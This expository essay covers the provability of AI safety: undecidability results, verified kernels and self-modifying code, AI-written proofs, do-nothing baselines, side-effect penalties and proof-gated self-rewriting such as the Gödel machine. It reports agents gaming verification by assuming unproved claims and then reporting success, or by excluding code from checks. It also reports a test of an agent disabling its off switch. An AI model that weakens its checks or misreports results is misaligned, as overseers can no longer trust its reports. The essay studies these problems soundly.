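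Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as a table of a computer's memory at each moment. For any machine M, one can write a sentence describing a complete run of M that ends in a halt. Some finite table fits this description exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A procedure that listed all such truths would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, even if every machine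 is finite and halts.

This rules out a single method that covers every finite machine of every size, but it doesn't apply to an engineer with one chosen design. Gumbau Mezquita himself states that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any fixed finite structure. He adds, correctly, that the search can be infeasible in the worst case, but a proof need not search every state. Even a guarantee for all sizes at once is sometimes easy to prove. The same proof covers the copy-and-delete loop whether the disk holds ten copies or a billion, provided that the program stops when a copy doesn't fit.

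His best reply is that a self-modifying system's next version may be a configuration nobody has checked. He is right that a proof about the current version guarantees nothing about the next one, unless the proof also covers the rewriting or the program requires a new proof before each rewrite.

### A verified kernel and verified self-modifying code

Engineers have proved a good deal about real software this way. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. The proof, written in Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, is roughly 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C.

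The proof works by refinement. An abstract specification describes what each kernel operation may do, and a more detailed one describes how. The proof shows that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. A safety property that holds for all behaviour the abstract specification allows therefore holds for the C code. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof covers the entire C implementation and rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

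Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built the proof, estimated in 2009 that the work took about 20 person-years, with roughly 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. If the compiler mistranslates a line of C, the theorem is still true, but the running kernel may misbehave.

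The seL4 proof treats the kernel's code as fixed. *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), by Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg, does not make that assumption. In an ordinary proof about machine code, each block of instructions has a precondition, a statement that must be true whenever the processor reaches the block. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg treat instructions as data in memory, so the precondition also states which instructions the block contains then. Before a jump, the proof must show that the destination's precondition holds, including the part about its instructions. If the program has overwritten the block, the proof must use the new version.

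Separation logic keeps these proofs manageable because a proof about one region of memory still holds after any write outside that region, so not every write requires proving everything about the code again. In the backup program described earlier, line 12 checks for a second copy before line 13 deletes the first. The proof about those lines still holds after a write elsewhere, but a write to line 12 requires a proof that the replacement check is good enough.

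They proved the method sound in the Coq proof assistant and applied it to working programs for MIPS and x86 processors. The examples include a boot loader (which reads code from a disk and then jumps to it), a program that generates specialised code while it runs, and code that keeps copying itself further along in memory. These programs are small, and a person worked out in advance what form the new code could take, but they show that self-modification itself does not prevent proof. An AI system that invents its own successors is harder to verify because nobody can describe the new code beforehand.

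### Proofs written by AI systems

Verified software is rare because it takes so much work to produce. One small kernel took twenty person-years. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this rarity more to the effort of writing proofs by hand than to any limitation of the theory. The effort required is now falling quickly.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could produce code and a proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82.2 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, 44.2 per cent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 26.8 per cent in Lean, a proof assistant that needs more explicit proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported Lean proofs of every theorem in a public benchmark. AI agents produced these proofs, typically in about three minutes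 and for roughly a dollar apiece, and the small core program of Lean checked every one. The tasks in the two papers differ, so these figures don't measure a single trend. The verifier's developers also verify code for customers, where someone must write the specifications from scratch, and they don't yet know how well the result will apply to that work.

Proofs about larger systems depend on lemmas, intermediate results that many later proofs share. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) took proof tasks from Rust systems and removed the lemmas that human experts had supplied. On the 460 tasks whose original proofs used such lemmas, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92 to 87 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 71 to 57. More recent agents can often work out their own intermediate steps. In *SeVerus* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's successful proofs divided the problem up differently and rarely reproduced the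 withheld lemmas.

Whole repositories are harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 repositories with many connected functions and specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote code and proofs that met 87.3 per cent of the specifications, but it completed only 27 repositories. Ten were not completed by any agent tested. The missing proofs usually depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found, so more attempts at the individual proofs would not have helped.

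Ye and colleagues also found agents making programs easier to prove safe, much as adding a test did for the backup program. In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, compared with 201 for the original code. The simpler programs behaved correctly but ran less efficiently.

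When proofs take little work, it becomes practical to require them where testing used to be the only practical check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Tobias Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote almost entirely, with all 49,280 proof obligations discharged. For one encryption scheme, Philipp compared about six hours of human supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer, and he estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times. He calls this single comparison illustrative only. Most of the modules are proven only never to overflow a number or read outside their memory, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

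One of his examples shows what such a guarantee can miss. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification mentioned the order of the fields, and making the proofs easier to produce would not have changed that. The error was discovered only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with an independent implementation.

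Agents sometimes also pass the check by weakening it. In an early version of another module, Philipp's agent inserted instructions to assume whatever it could not prove, and then reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification instead. The agent therefore must not be able to alter the checker, and somebody has to verify the checker too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for other programs' answers. A validator that could accept a false proof passed all of the agents' own tests, and one checker passed verification although it could print the wrong verdict. Independent reviews and tests found these faults.

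The most direct evidence about specifications comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which provides formal specifications for 500 real software problems. About a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. Supplying a correct formal specification raised the share of problems solved from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. When the agent had to write its own specifications, it did no better than with none, and only 56 per cent of them passed an audit. The faulty specifications usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. The rule "never delete the last copy" has the same gap, since it doesn't require a backup program to copy anything.

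## What the do-nothing program shows and where it fails

A backup program that never does anything visible will never delete the last copy of a file, leak a secret or overwrite somebody's work. The safety proof takes one sentence: the program takes no visible action, so it takes no forbidden action.

The same proof works for every pure prohibition, meaning a specification that only forbids certain visible actions. The do-nothing program satisfies any number of these at once, so a provably safe program exists for every list of forbidden actions. This refutes the claim that nobody can prove any program safe, but it doesn't show that this is possible for a useful program. The backup program that checks for a second copy before it deletes anything is a better example, because people would want to run it.

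### Why no procedure confirms every program on its side

The do-nothing program also supplied the contrast in the proof of Rice's theorem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* draws a more precise conclusion from it. Any requirement on visible behaviour divides programs into those that comply and those that don't. If each group has at least one member, the group that contains the do-nothing program is not confirmable, so any procedure that never confirms a program outside that group must miss some programs in it.

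A group is confirmable only if some procedure can list finite records of behaviour such that a program belongs to the group exactly when it produces at least one of them. If the group containing the do-nothing program were confirmable, the empty record would have to be on its list, because that program never produces any other. But every program has produced the empty record before it does anything, so every program would belong to the group. The other group would then have no members, which contradicts the assumption that it has some.

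The programs built earlier to prove Rice's theorem give the same result. Each behaves like the do-nothing program if some machine M never halts, and like a member of the other group if M halts. A procedure that could confirm every program in the do-nothing program's group would therefore confirm every case of non-halting.

This conclusion explains two earlier results, that no procedure can confirm every program that never deletes the last copy, and that none can confirm every program that leaves some request unanswered. The oddest case is the requirement "never do anything visible". The programs that meet it are exactly those that behave like the do-nothing program, and no procedure can confirm all of them. An empty loop is easy to recognise, but the Goldbach program does nothing visible only if the conjecture is true.

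### Guarantees that the do-nothing program also meets

It is worth checking whether the do-nothing program meets a specification before spending months proving that another program does. If the do-nothing program meets it, the proof is no evidence that the other program is useful. The proof may still be worth having, since people want a backup program that never deletes the last copy, but they need other evidence that it makes backups.

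People who evaluate AI agents have run into this problem. In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain required text. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket for a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that ignores the customer also leaves it in the right state.

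*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar but slightly smaller problem on the shop side, where an empty run passed 5 of 115 tasks. The scorer was otherwise fairly strict. When somebody corrupted a single database write in a run that had passed, the scorer rejected that run.

The obvious fix is to require visible actions, such as looking up the ticket and telling the customer why there will be no refund. The do-nothing program then fails, but a specification that excludes it can still be nearly worthless. For example, some τ-bench tasks require the agent's reply to include text as short as "4", and an agent can pass those by sending the customer all the data it has. The do-nothing test therefore catches only one kind of empty guarantee.

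### When doing nothing breaks the rule

A small change to a rule's wording can change whether the do-nothing program satisfies it. "Never delete the last copy" restricts only the program's actions, so a program that does nothing satisfies it. "At least one copy exists at all times" also depends on events outside the program, so the do-nothing program will soon violate it if the disk holding the only copy starts to fail.

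Both rules are safety properties, because any violation shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. "Answer within ten seconds" is also a safety property, but the do-nothing program violates it after ten seconds. The do-nothing program therefore satisfies only those safety properties that are pure prohibitions.

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which Pérez-Acle uses as an illustration, contains both kinds of rule, a prohibition and a duty. A robot must not injure a human being, and it must not allow one to come to harm through inaction. A robot that never moves obeys the prohibition but breaks the duty whenever it could have pulled someone out of the way of a car.

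The do-nothing program therefore need not be friendly. It meets only half of Yudkowsky's definition, and it falls further short once friendliness includes a duty to prevent harm. A system may also fail to be friendly if it is so careful that it spends all its time looking for a proof that its next action is friendly. If it never finds one, it outwardly behaves like the do-nothing program, and people it could have saved may die while it searches.

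A duty has to be limited, though, or no program could fulfil it. No program can prevent all harm, but an engineer can write down a duty such as "Sound the alarm within thirty seconds of detecting smoke" and prove that a program fulfils it, given assumptions about the detector and the siren. The do-nothing program doesn't show whether a program can fulfil such duties and obey the prohibitions at the same time.

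### What to do when no proof is found

A system that acts only on proofs needs something to do when it hasn't found one. "Do nothing" sounds like the cautious choice, but it could mean at least three things:

- **Taking the null action.** The system stays on, sends no command (or a fixed default) for one step, and chooses again at the next step.
- **Shutting down.** The system gives up all its later choices as well.
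- **Keeping the current program.** The system rejects a proposed successor, and the current program carries on acting as before.

Suppose a program refreshes a file's only backup every night by deleting the old version and then writing the new one. One evening, the original is lost while its contents are still in memory. If the program pauses for one step after the deletion, little harm is done, because it can still write the new version afterwards. If it shuts down at that point, the file is gone. If it rejects a proposed rewrite and keeps its current code, it will keep taking the same risk every night. Writing the new version before deleting the old one would make it safe to stop at either step.

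*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) distinguishes inaction from shutdown. Shutdown is an action that puts the system in a state it never leaves. The paper's one-round model uses inaction only as a hypothetical baseline and assumes that it leaves the world unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot waiting for a reply, but false for a machine that is already moving or a program halfway through a job. The many-round model treats inaction as an ordinary action, and the world can change while the system does nothing.

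What makes a fallback safe is a condition on the states the system gets into. Call a state recoverable if following the fallback from there leads only to safe states, however long the system follows it. The fallback is safe to rely on if every state the system may enter is recoverable. A system can ensure this as follows:

```
start in a recoverable state
repeat:
    look for an action that can lead only to recoverable states
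    if the search finds one in time: take it
    otherwise: take the next step of the fallback
```

Recoverability is an invariant of this loop. It holds at the start. An approved action preserves it because the search has checked every state the action could lead to, and a step of the fallback preserves it because the rest of the fallback is still safe. No matter how often the search fails, the system becomes less useful but not less safe. But the system has to check the fallback before it acts, because proving that a state should have been avoided doesn't help once the system is in it and has no safe way out.

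### A car at 20 metres per second

A moving car shows why sending no command can be a bad fallback. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². It takes 20 / 5 = 4 seconds to stop, and the distance it covers is:

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

With a wall 50 metres ahead, the car is in a recoverable state if the fallback is to brake, because it would stop with 10 metres to spare. If the fallback is to send no command, the car keeps rolling and, ignoring friction, hits the wall after 2.5 seconds without slowing down. Switching off the computer has the same result unless the engineers built the brakes to engage when commands stop arriving, and even then the car needs 40 metres to stop.

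The car also covers distance while it searches for a proof. Suppose it chooses a new plan every half second, covering 10 metres in that time. It may then commit to another half second at this speed only if at least 50 metres are clear. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) uses this interval and has the car start braking whenever it fails to find a new plan in time. By that paper's formulas, a car with a top speed of 20 m/s must plan at least 2.5 seconds ahead and see at least 60 metres, plus a small margin. The car covers 10 of those 60 metres while working out a plan, 10 while following it, and 40 while braking.

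Roboticists have used the same induction for years. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan consists of a short stretch the car intends to drive, followed by an emergency manoeuvre. The car adopts a new plan only after verifying both parts. If verification fails, it carries out the emergency manoeuvre it verified at the previous step. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same rule to a car that can't see round corners, and requires the next step to have a safe fallback for every movement other road users might make.

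A planner can also run out of time partway through its calculation. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists three options for that case: the latest safe plan from the unfinished calculation, a part of the previous plan that is still valid, or a safe route to a stop. Only the last resembles doing nothing, and even that may require several seconds of careful driving.

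The fallback must also end in a state where the car can stay. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) assumes a set of final states that the car will not leave while it follows a designated fallback such as controlled braking. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) also explicitly requires the induction to start with the car in a safe state and with a known safe sequence of commands. The loop cannot supply these if they are missing.

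All these guarantees depend on how other people drive. A car that has stopped in the fast lane is safe only if the driver behind it brakes. The calculations usually assume that others obey the traffic rules, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that when they don't, the emergency manoeuvre might cause a collision. This is why engineers aim for something more specific than stopping, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. The proof that the fallback is safe depends on the accuracy of the model of the road, and the same applies to a veto module that blocks an action and substitutes a default.

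### Inaction as a yardstick for side effects

Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if its designers never thought about vases. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise side effects in general, by comparing what the agent brings about with some baseline. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives this total reward at each step:

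r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and d measures how far the resulting state sₜ₊₁ deviates from a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁. The number β sets how much deviations matter. An agent told to make an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The robot should walk around the vase, because the detour gives up little reward. One choice of d is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, so breaking a hundred vases counts for more than breaking one.

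The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its task. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, an agent penalised for options lost relative to the starting state took the dish off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

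The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A version that counted only irreversible losses avoided this, since lifting a vase off a belt is easy to undo.

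Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is penalized once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by destroying it later. The penalty measures how much an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In their small test worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects that nobody had specified.

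Looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The same thing happened in a test by Turner and colleagues, where the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch at the first step then incurs a penalty of 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable it at the next. If disabling the switch is instead compared with being shut down, the penalty is 250 at the discount factor they used. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice and comparing the results fixes this, but it requires a model of the environment.

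Even with this remedy, the comparison is unreliable if the null action is itself harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline, but that works only for driving, and they know of no general way to choose one. As with the fallback at 20 m/s, the designer has assumed that doing nothing is harmless.

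More recent work still uses the stepwise baseline and still faces much of the difficulty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for the reasons above but penalises only changes for the worse. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) compare an agent's options with a baseline action that they assume is harmless in every state, and acknowledge that choosing such an action can be hard. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents by evaluating the finished agent, for instance with simulated tools.

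*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses inaction to measure value, whereas the penalties above measure change. Its baseline is how well things are expected to go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse is detrimental. Large changes don't count against an agent if they are improvements, so it has no reason to smash a vase it has rescued. But somebody has to know the designer's preferences, a requirement the side-effect penalties were meant to avoid.

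A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value, but hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the expected value when events unfold without regard to what people want, such as in a world whose state is drawn at random at every step. If the baseline value is 100 and this second value is 0, an agent that achieves 40 has lost 60 per cent of the difference between them.

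A world without the agent can also differ from one where the agent is present but does nothing. Suppose a hospital installs a monitoring program and cancels the nurses' night rounds. If the program then does nothing, it violates no prohibition, but the patients are worse off than if the hospital had never installed it.

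## Requiring a safety proof before each self-modification

A self-modifying program can act as a gatekeeper for its own successors. It runs its current version until it has a proof that the next one is safe, and discards any candidate for which it finds no proof:

```
current = the initial program
repeat:
    keep running current, and meanwhile:
        candidate = a proposed successor
        search, up to a time limit, for a proof that candidate
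            is safe and contains an adequate acceptance check
    if the checker accepts such a proof: switch to candidate
    otherwise: keep current
```

The proposals can come from a person, a language model or a random-number generator, because the check depends only on the candidate and its proof. A poor source of proposals wastes time but doesn't make the system less safe.

The successor also needs an adequate check on its own updates. Suppose a backup program never deletes the last copy of a file but installs any update it receives. Its own actions are safe, but the next update might delete everything. The simplest adequate check is an exact copy of the current one, which the program can confirm by comparing the two texts. Replacing the check or the proof system behind it is harder and involves Löb's theorem, so we assume for now that every version keeps the same check.

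### Why every version is safe

The safety argument has five premises:

1. The initial program is safe and contains the check.
2. The proof system is sound, so whatever it proves about a program is true.
3. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. The program has no other way to change its code.
5. The switch from one version to the next is itself safe.

The proof is by induction. The first version is safe and contains the check. Suppose the same is true of version n. Version n can install version n + 1 only through the check, so the checker must have accepted a proof that version n + 1 is safe and contains the check. That proof is valid by premise 3, and its conclusion is true by premise 2. Every version is therefore safe and contains the check.

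Any violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, either while some version is running or during a switch. The induction excludes the first case and premise 5 excludes the second, so no violation ever happens, however many rewrites there are. This last inference doesn't work for liveness properties. Each version might be certain to copy a file eventually if left running, but hand over to its successor first, so no version ever copies it.

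The check doesn't cover the first version, so someone has to prove that version safe separately. Premise 4 is easy to break by accident. A bug that writes past the end of a table could alter the program's code, and so could an operator who installs an update by hand. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a self-improving system with a machine-checked proof that nothing bypasses its controls. The proof covers a model of the system, so the real code also has to match the model.

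Another precaution is to keep the checker where the program can't modify it. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent rewrites its own methods for proving theorems, while a fixed runtime uses the Lean proof assistant to check its proofs. This protects proof checking from the agent's changes, but it doesn't prove that the agent's new code is safe. A new version only has to pass a code validity test before the runtime evaluates it.

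### A tank controller that changes its threshold

Suppose the water in a tank must stay at or below level 9. At each step, a controller reads the level. If the level is below a threshold θ, the controller adds 1 unit of water. Otherwise it opens a drain, which lowers the level by a varying amount. The controller starts with θ = 7 and proposes a higher threshold to keep more water in reserve.

Raising θ to 8 is safe. If the level is below 8, adding 1 unit leaves it below 9. If the level is from 8 to 9, the controller drains the tank. So if the level is at or below 9 when the new version takes over, it stays at or below 9. The level does start there, because the same proof with 7 in place of 8 shows that the old version keeps it at or below 9.

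Raising θ to 8.5 is unsafe. The tank might drain from level 9 to 8.4, which is below the new threshold, so the controller would add a unit and raise the level to 9.4. A sound proof system can't prove this candidate safe, so the controller keeps its current threshold.

The verdict depends on the facts about the tank. If the level starts at a whole number and the drain always removes exactly 1 unit, the level is always a whole number. A controller with θ = 8.5 then adds water only at level 8 or lower, and the level never goes above 9. With these facts, the candidate is safe, but proving it requires an axiom about the drain. Without that axiom, a verifier would return "unknown".

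With a variable drain, the acceptance check for thresholds can simply be θ ≤ 8. Any higher threshold lets the controller add a unit at some level above 8, so the rule is both sound and complete for this small family of programs. Because the check concerns only safety, it also accepts θ = 0, even though the controller then never adds water.

The tank example also shows that switching between two safe programs can be unsafe. Suppose the controller is lowering its threshold from 8 to 7.5. The level is 7.4, so the old version starts adding a unit. If the new version takes over before the water arrives, it also reads 7.4 and adds a unit, and the level reaches 9.4. Switching only after a step is complete prevents this. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) deals with a similar problem for AI agents whose rules change while they are using outside tools. Its Lean proofs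 cover rule updates that happen all at once or not at all, so each tool call comes either before or after the update.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design that requires a proof before each rewrite is the Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*), named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could improve any part of its own software, including the part that looks for improvements. Each proof must show that the rewrite is useful.

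The machine runs in steps from t = 1 to the end of its life at step T. Its state s(t) is a string of bits that includes a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software p. A fixed rule F, which represents the hardware, computes each state from the previous state and the environment:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

The software starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem-solver that acts in the world, and the other is a proof searcher. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility function u, which is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

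u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The designer also gives the machine axioms describing the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may only be a set of possible probability distributions. The axioms also include ordinary mathematics and probability theory. By the recursion theorem, the software can include a full description of itself.

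The proof searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. A technique can affect the current proof only through six instructions:

- add an axiom
- apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems
- delete a theorem to free memory
- store a proposed rewriting program, called `switchprog`
- check whether the last theorem justifies running `switchprog`
- turn an observed piece of the machine's memory into a theorem about what it contained at a particular time

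None of these can insert a false step if the axioms are true and the observations are accurate, so the machine doesn't need a separate proof checker.

Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer techniques. In phase i of the search, the machine runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for at most 2ⁱP(w) steps. The whole search takes at most about 1/P(w) times as long as technique w would take alone. Schmidhuber calls this optimal because the factor 1/P(w) doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but the factor can be enormous. With fifty equally likely instructions, it is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, for a technique of ten instructions. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to reduce such delays, but it has to find the first proof with the slow searcher.

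The search is for a target theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The machine runs `switchprog` at time t₁ if the switchbit is 1, and otherwise keeps running its current software, including the search for other rewrites. If it finds a proof of this theorem before t₁, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to `switchprog`, which can rewrite all the software. Nothing else can set the bit or start `switchprog`, and this restriction is the machine's version of premise 4.

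The proof only has to establish which expected utility is larger. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to carry out, it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility.

Schmidhuber's global-optimality theorem follows because the right-hand side, the utility of carrying on, already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The left-hand side, the utility of switching, also includes the effects of every later rewrite, since those rewrites change future rewards. This is why Schmidhuber says one proof covers all levels of self-improvement at once.

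"Global" is a strong word for this result, because the theorem only compares the switch with waiting for this particular searcher. A much better program that the searcher would never find doesn't count. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can be false, and a switch is guaranteed to be an improvement only if the axioms are true. Suppose an axiom puts the output of the tank's pump at half a unit when the pump really adds a whole one. This axiom could be consistent with the others, but it would let the machine prove that θ = 8.5 is safe.

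Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some environments it may never prove one. He adds that humans, too, can't do much with an improvement nobody can prove useful. That seems too pessimistic, because engineers regularly adopt changes after testing them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have abandoned such proofs in favour of statistical tests.

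### Why higher utility is not safety

Suppose a Gödel machine controls the tank and receives a reward equal to the water level at each step, with no penalty for going above 9. If it can prove that θ = 8.5 leads to more reward than θ = 7, it will switch, and the water would rise above the limit even though the proof is valid.

When outcomes are uncertain, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty for a violation. Suppose the designer subtracts 1,000 from the utility for a violation, and a rewrite would add 10 units of reward on average but raise the chance of a violation by half a percentage point. The extra risk lowers expected utility by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the rewrite has a net gain of 5 and the machine adopts it. A larger penalty would prevent this rewrite, but not one with a large enough gain.

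Proving the target theorem doesn't prove that a successor is safe, even if the utility function measures only safety. Suppose the utility is 1 if the tank never exceeds its limit and 0 if it ever does. If the current program has a 90 per cent chance of a violation, a successor with an 80 per cent chance satisfies the target theorem, although it is still unsafe. The acceptance check described earlier would reject this successor because it requires a safety proof for the candidate itself, regardless of the current program.

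A Gödel machine also doesn't have to keep its check. In Schmidhuber's example, the most rewarding behaviour in an environment is to repeat one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, so the machine may delete its proof searcher. It may even change its utility function if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. A designer who wants safety can require a proof before each rewrite that the successor is safe and keeps the check, as well as a proof that it has higher utility. The induction then works as before.

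### Can a system that keeps changing have a guarantee?

*The Undecidability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), another version of the paper on persistence described earlier, concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. If he is right, the acceptance check can't do what it is supposed to do in the induction.

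His theorem concerns a property P of programs' behaviour and a rewriting rule Φ, a procedure that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. It has three conditions:

- If two programs behave identically, their rewritten versions also behave identically.
- The do-nothing program lacks P, and so does its rewritten version.
- At least one program has P but loses it when Φ rewrites it.

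Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it and its rewritten version both have P or both lack it. The first condition makes this matching a property of behaviour, and the other two ensure that at least one program matches its rewritten version and at least one doesn't, as Rice's theorem requires.

The second condition excludes pure prohibitions, since the do-nothing program satisfies them. This exclusion makes little difference, because the proof also works if the do-nothing program has P both before and after.

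The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about lasting safety doesn't follow from it. The theorem covers programs whose current status may be unknown, while the conclusion is about whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, P is the property of returning an answer on every input, and a rule turns every program into one that never answers on any input except possibly 0. Every program that has P therefore loses it, so an algorithm that always answers "it will lose P" is right about every program known to have P. The only undecidable question is whether a program has P to begin with.

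For other rules, the question is undecidable even for safe programs. One such rule adds "delete the last copy of the file" after a program's final line. The new line runs only if the original program halts, so predicting the outcome for every safe program would again solve the halting problem.

Adding an acceptance check makes any such rewriting rule Φ harmless. The checked rule computes the successor Φ proposes and searches for a limited time for a proof that the successor is safe. If the checker accepts a proof, the rule adopts the successor. Otherwise it keeps the current program. If the proof system is sound and the checker is correct, the checked rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the third condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. If we know a program is safe, we also know its next version will be safe.

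The system can still change forever. Suppose the tank controller moves θ halfway to 8 at each rewrite, so that θ is 7, then 7.5, then 7.75, and so on. Each version behaves differently from the one before, because at levels between their thresholds one adds water and the other drains it. Every threshold is below 8, so the two-case proof covers the whole infinite sequence. This disproves the claim that only systems that have stopped changing can have a guarantee.

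Lu gives an example of much freer self-modification. An agent learns a hidden yes-or-no rule about numbers by asking a teacher. In one case, the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain binary digits, all among the last three, are 1. The agent may rewrite the part of itself that chooses questions, but a protected guard accepts a question only if earlier answers don't already settle it. After the agent has asked about 3 and 5, the answer for 6 follows from those two answers, so the guard rejects 6 and can instead ask about 1 from a supplied list. Three questions are always enough to learn the rule exactly, however the part that chooses questions changes.

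In Lu's experiments with twelve digits, the kind of number the agent was likely to meet changed partway through. Averaged over the learning period after the change, a question-chooser that rewrote itself had settled the answers for about 50 per cent of the numbers the agent was likely to meet, compared with 9 per cent for one that stayed fixed. Both ended with a correct rule. A simple greedy method did better than either and needed less computation, so the results give little reason to prefer self-modification, but they show that a fixed guard can allow useful changes. The guarantee covers only this kind of rule and assumes that the guard never changes.

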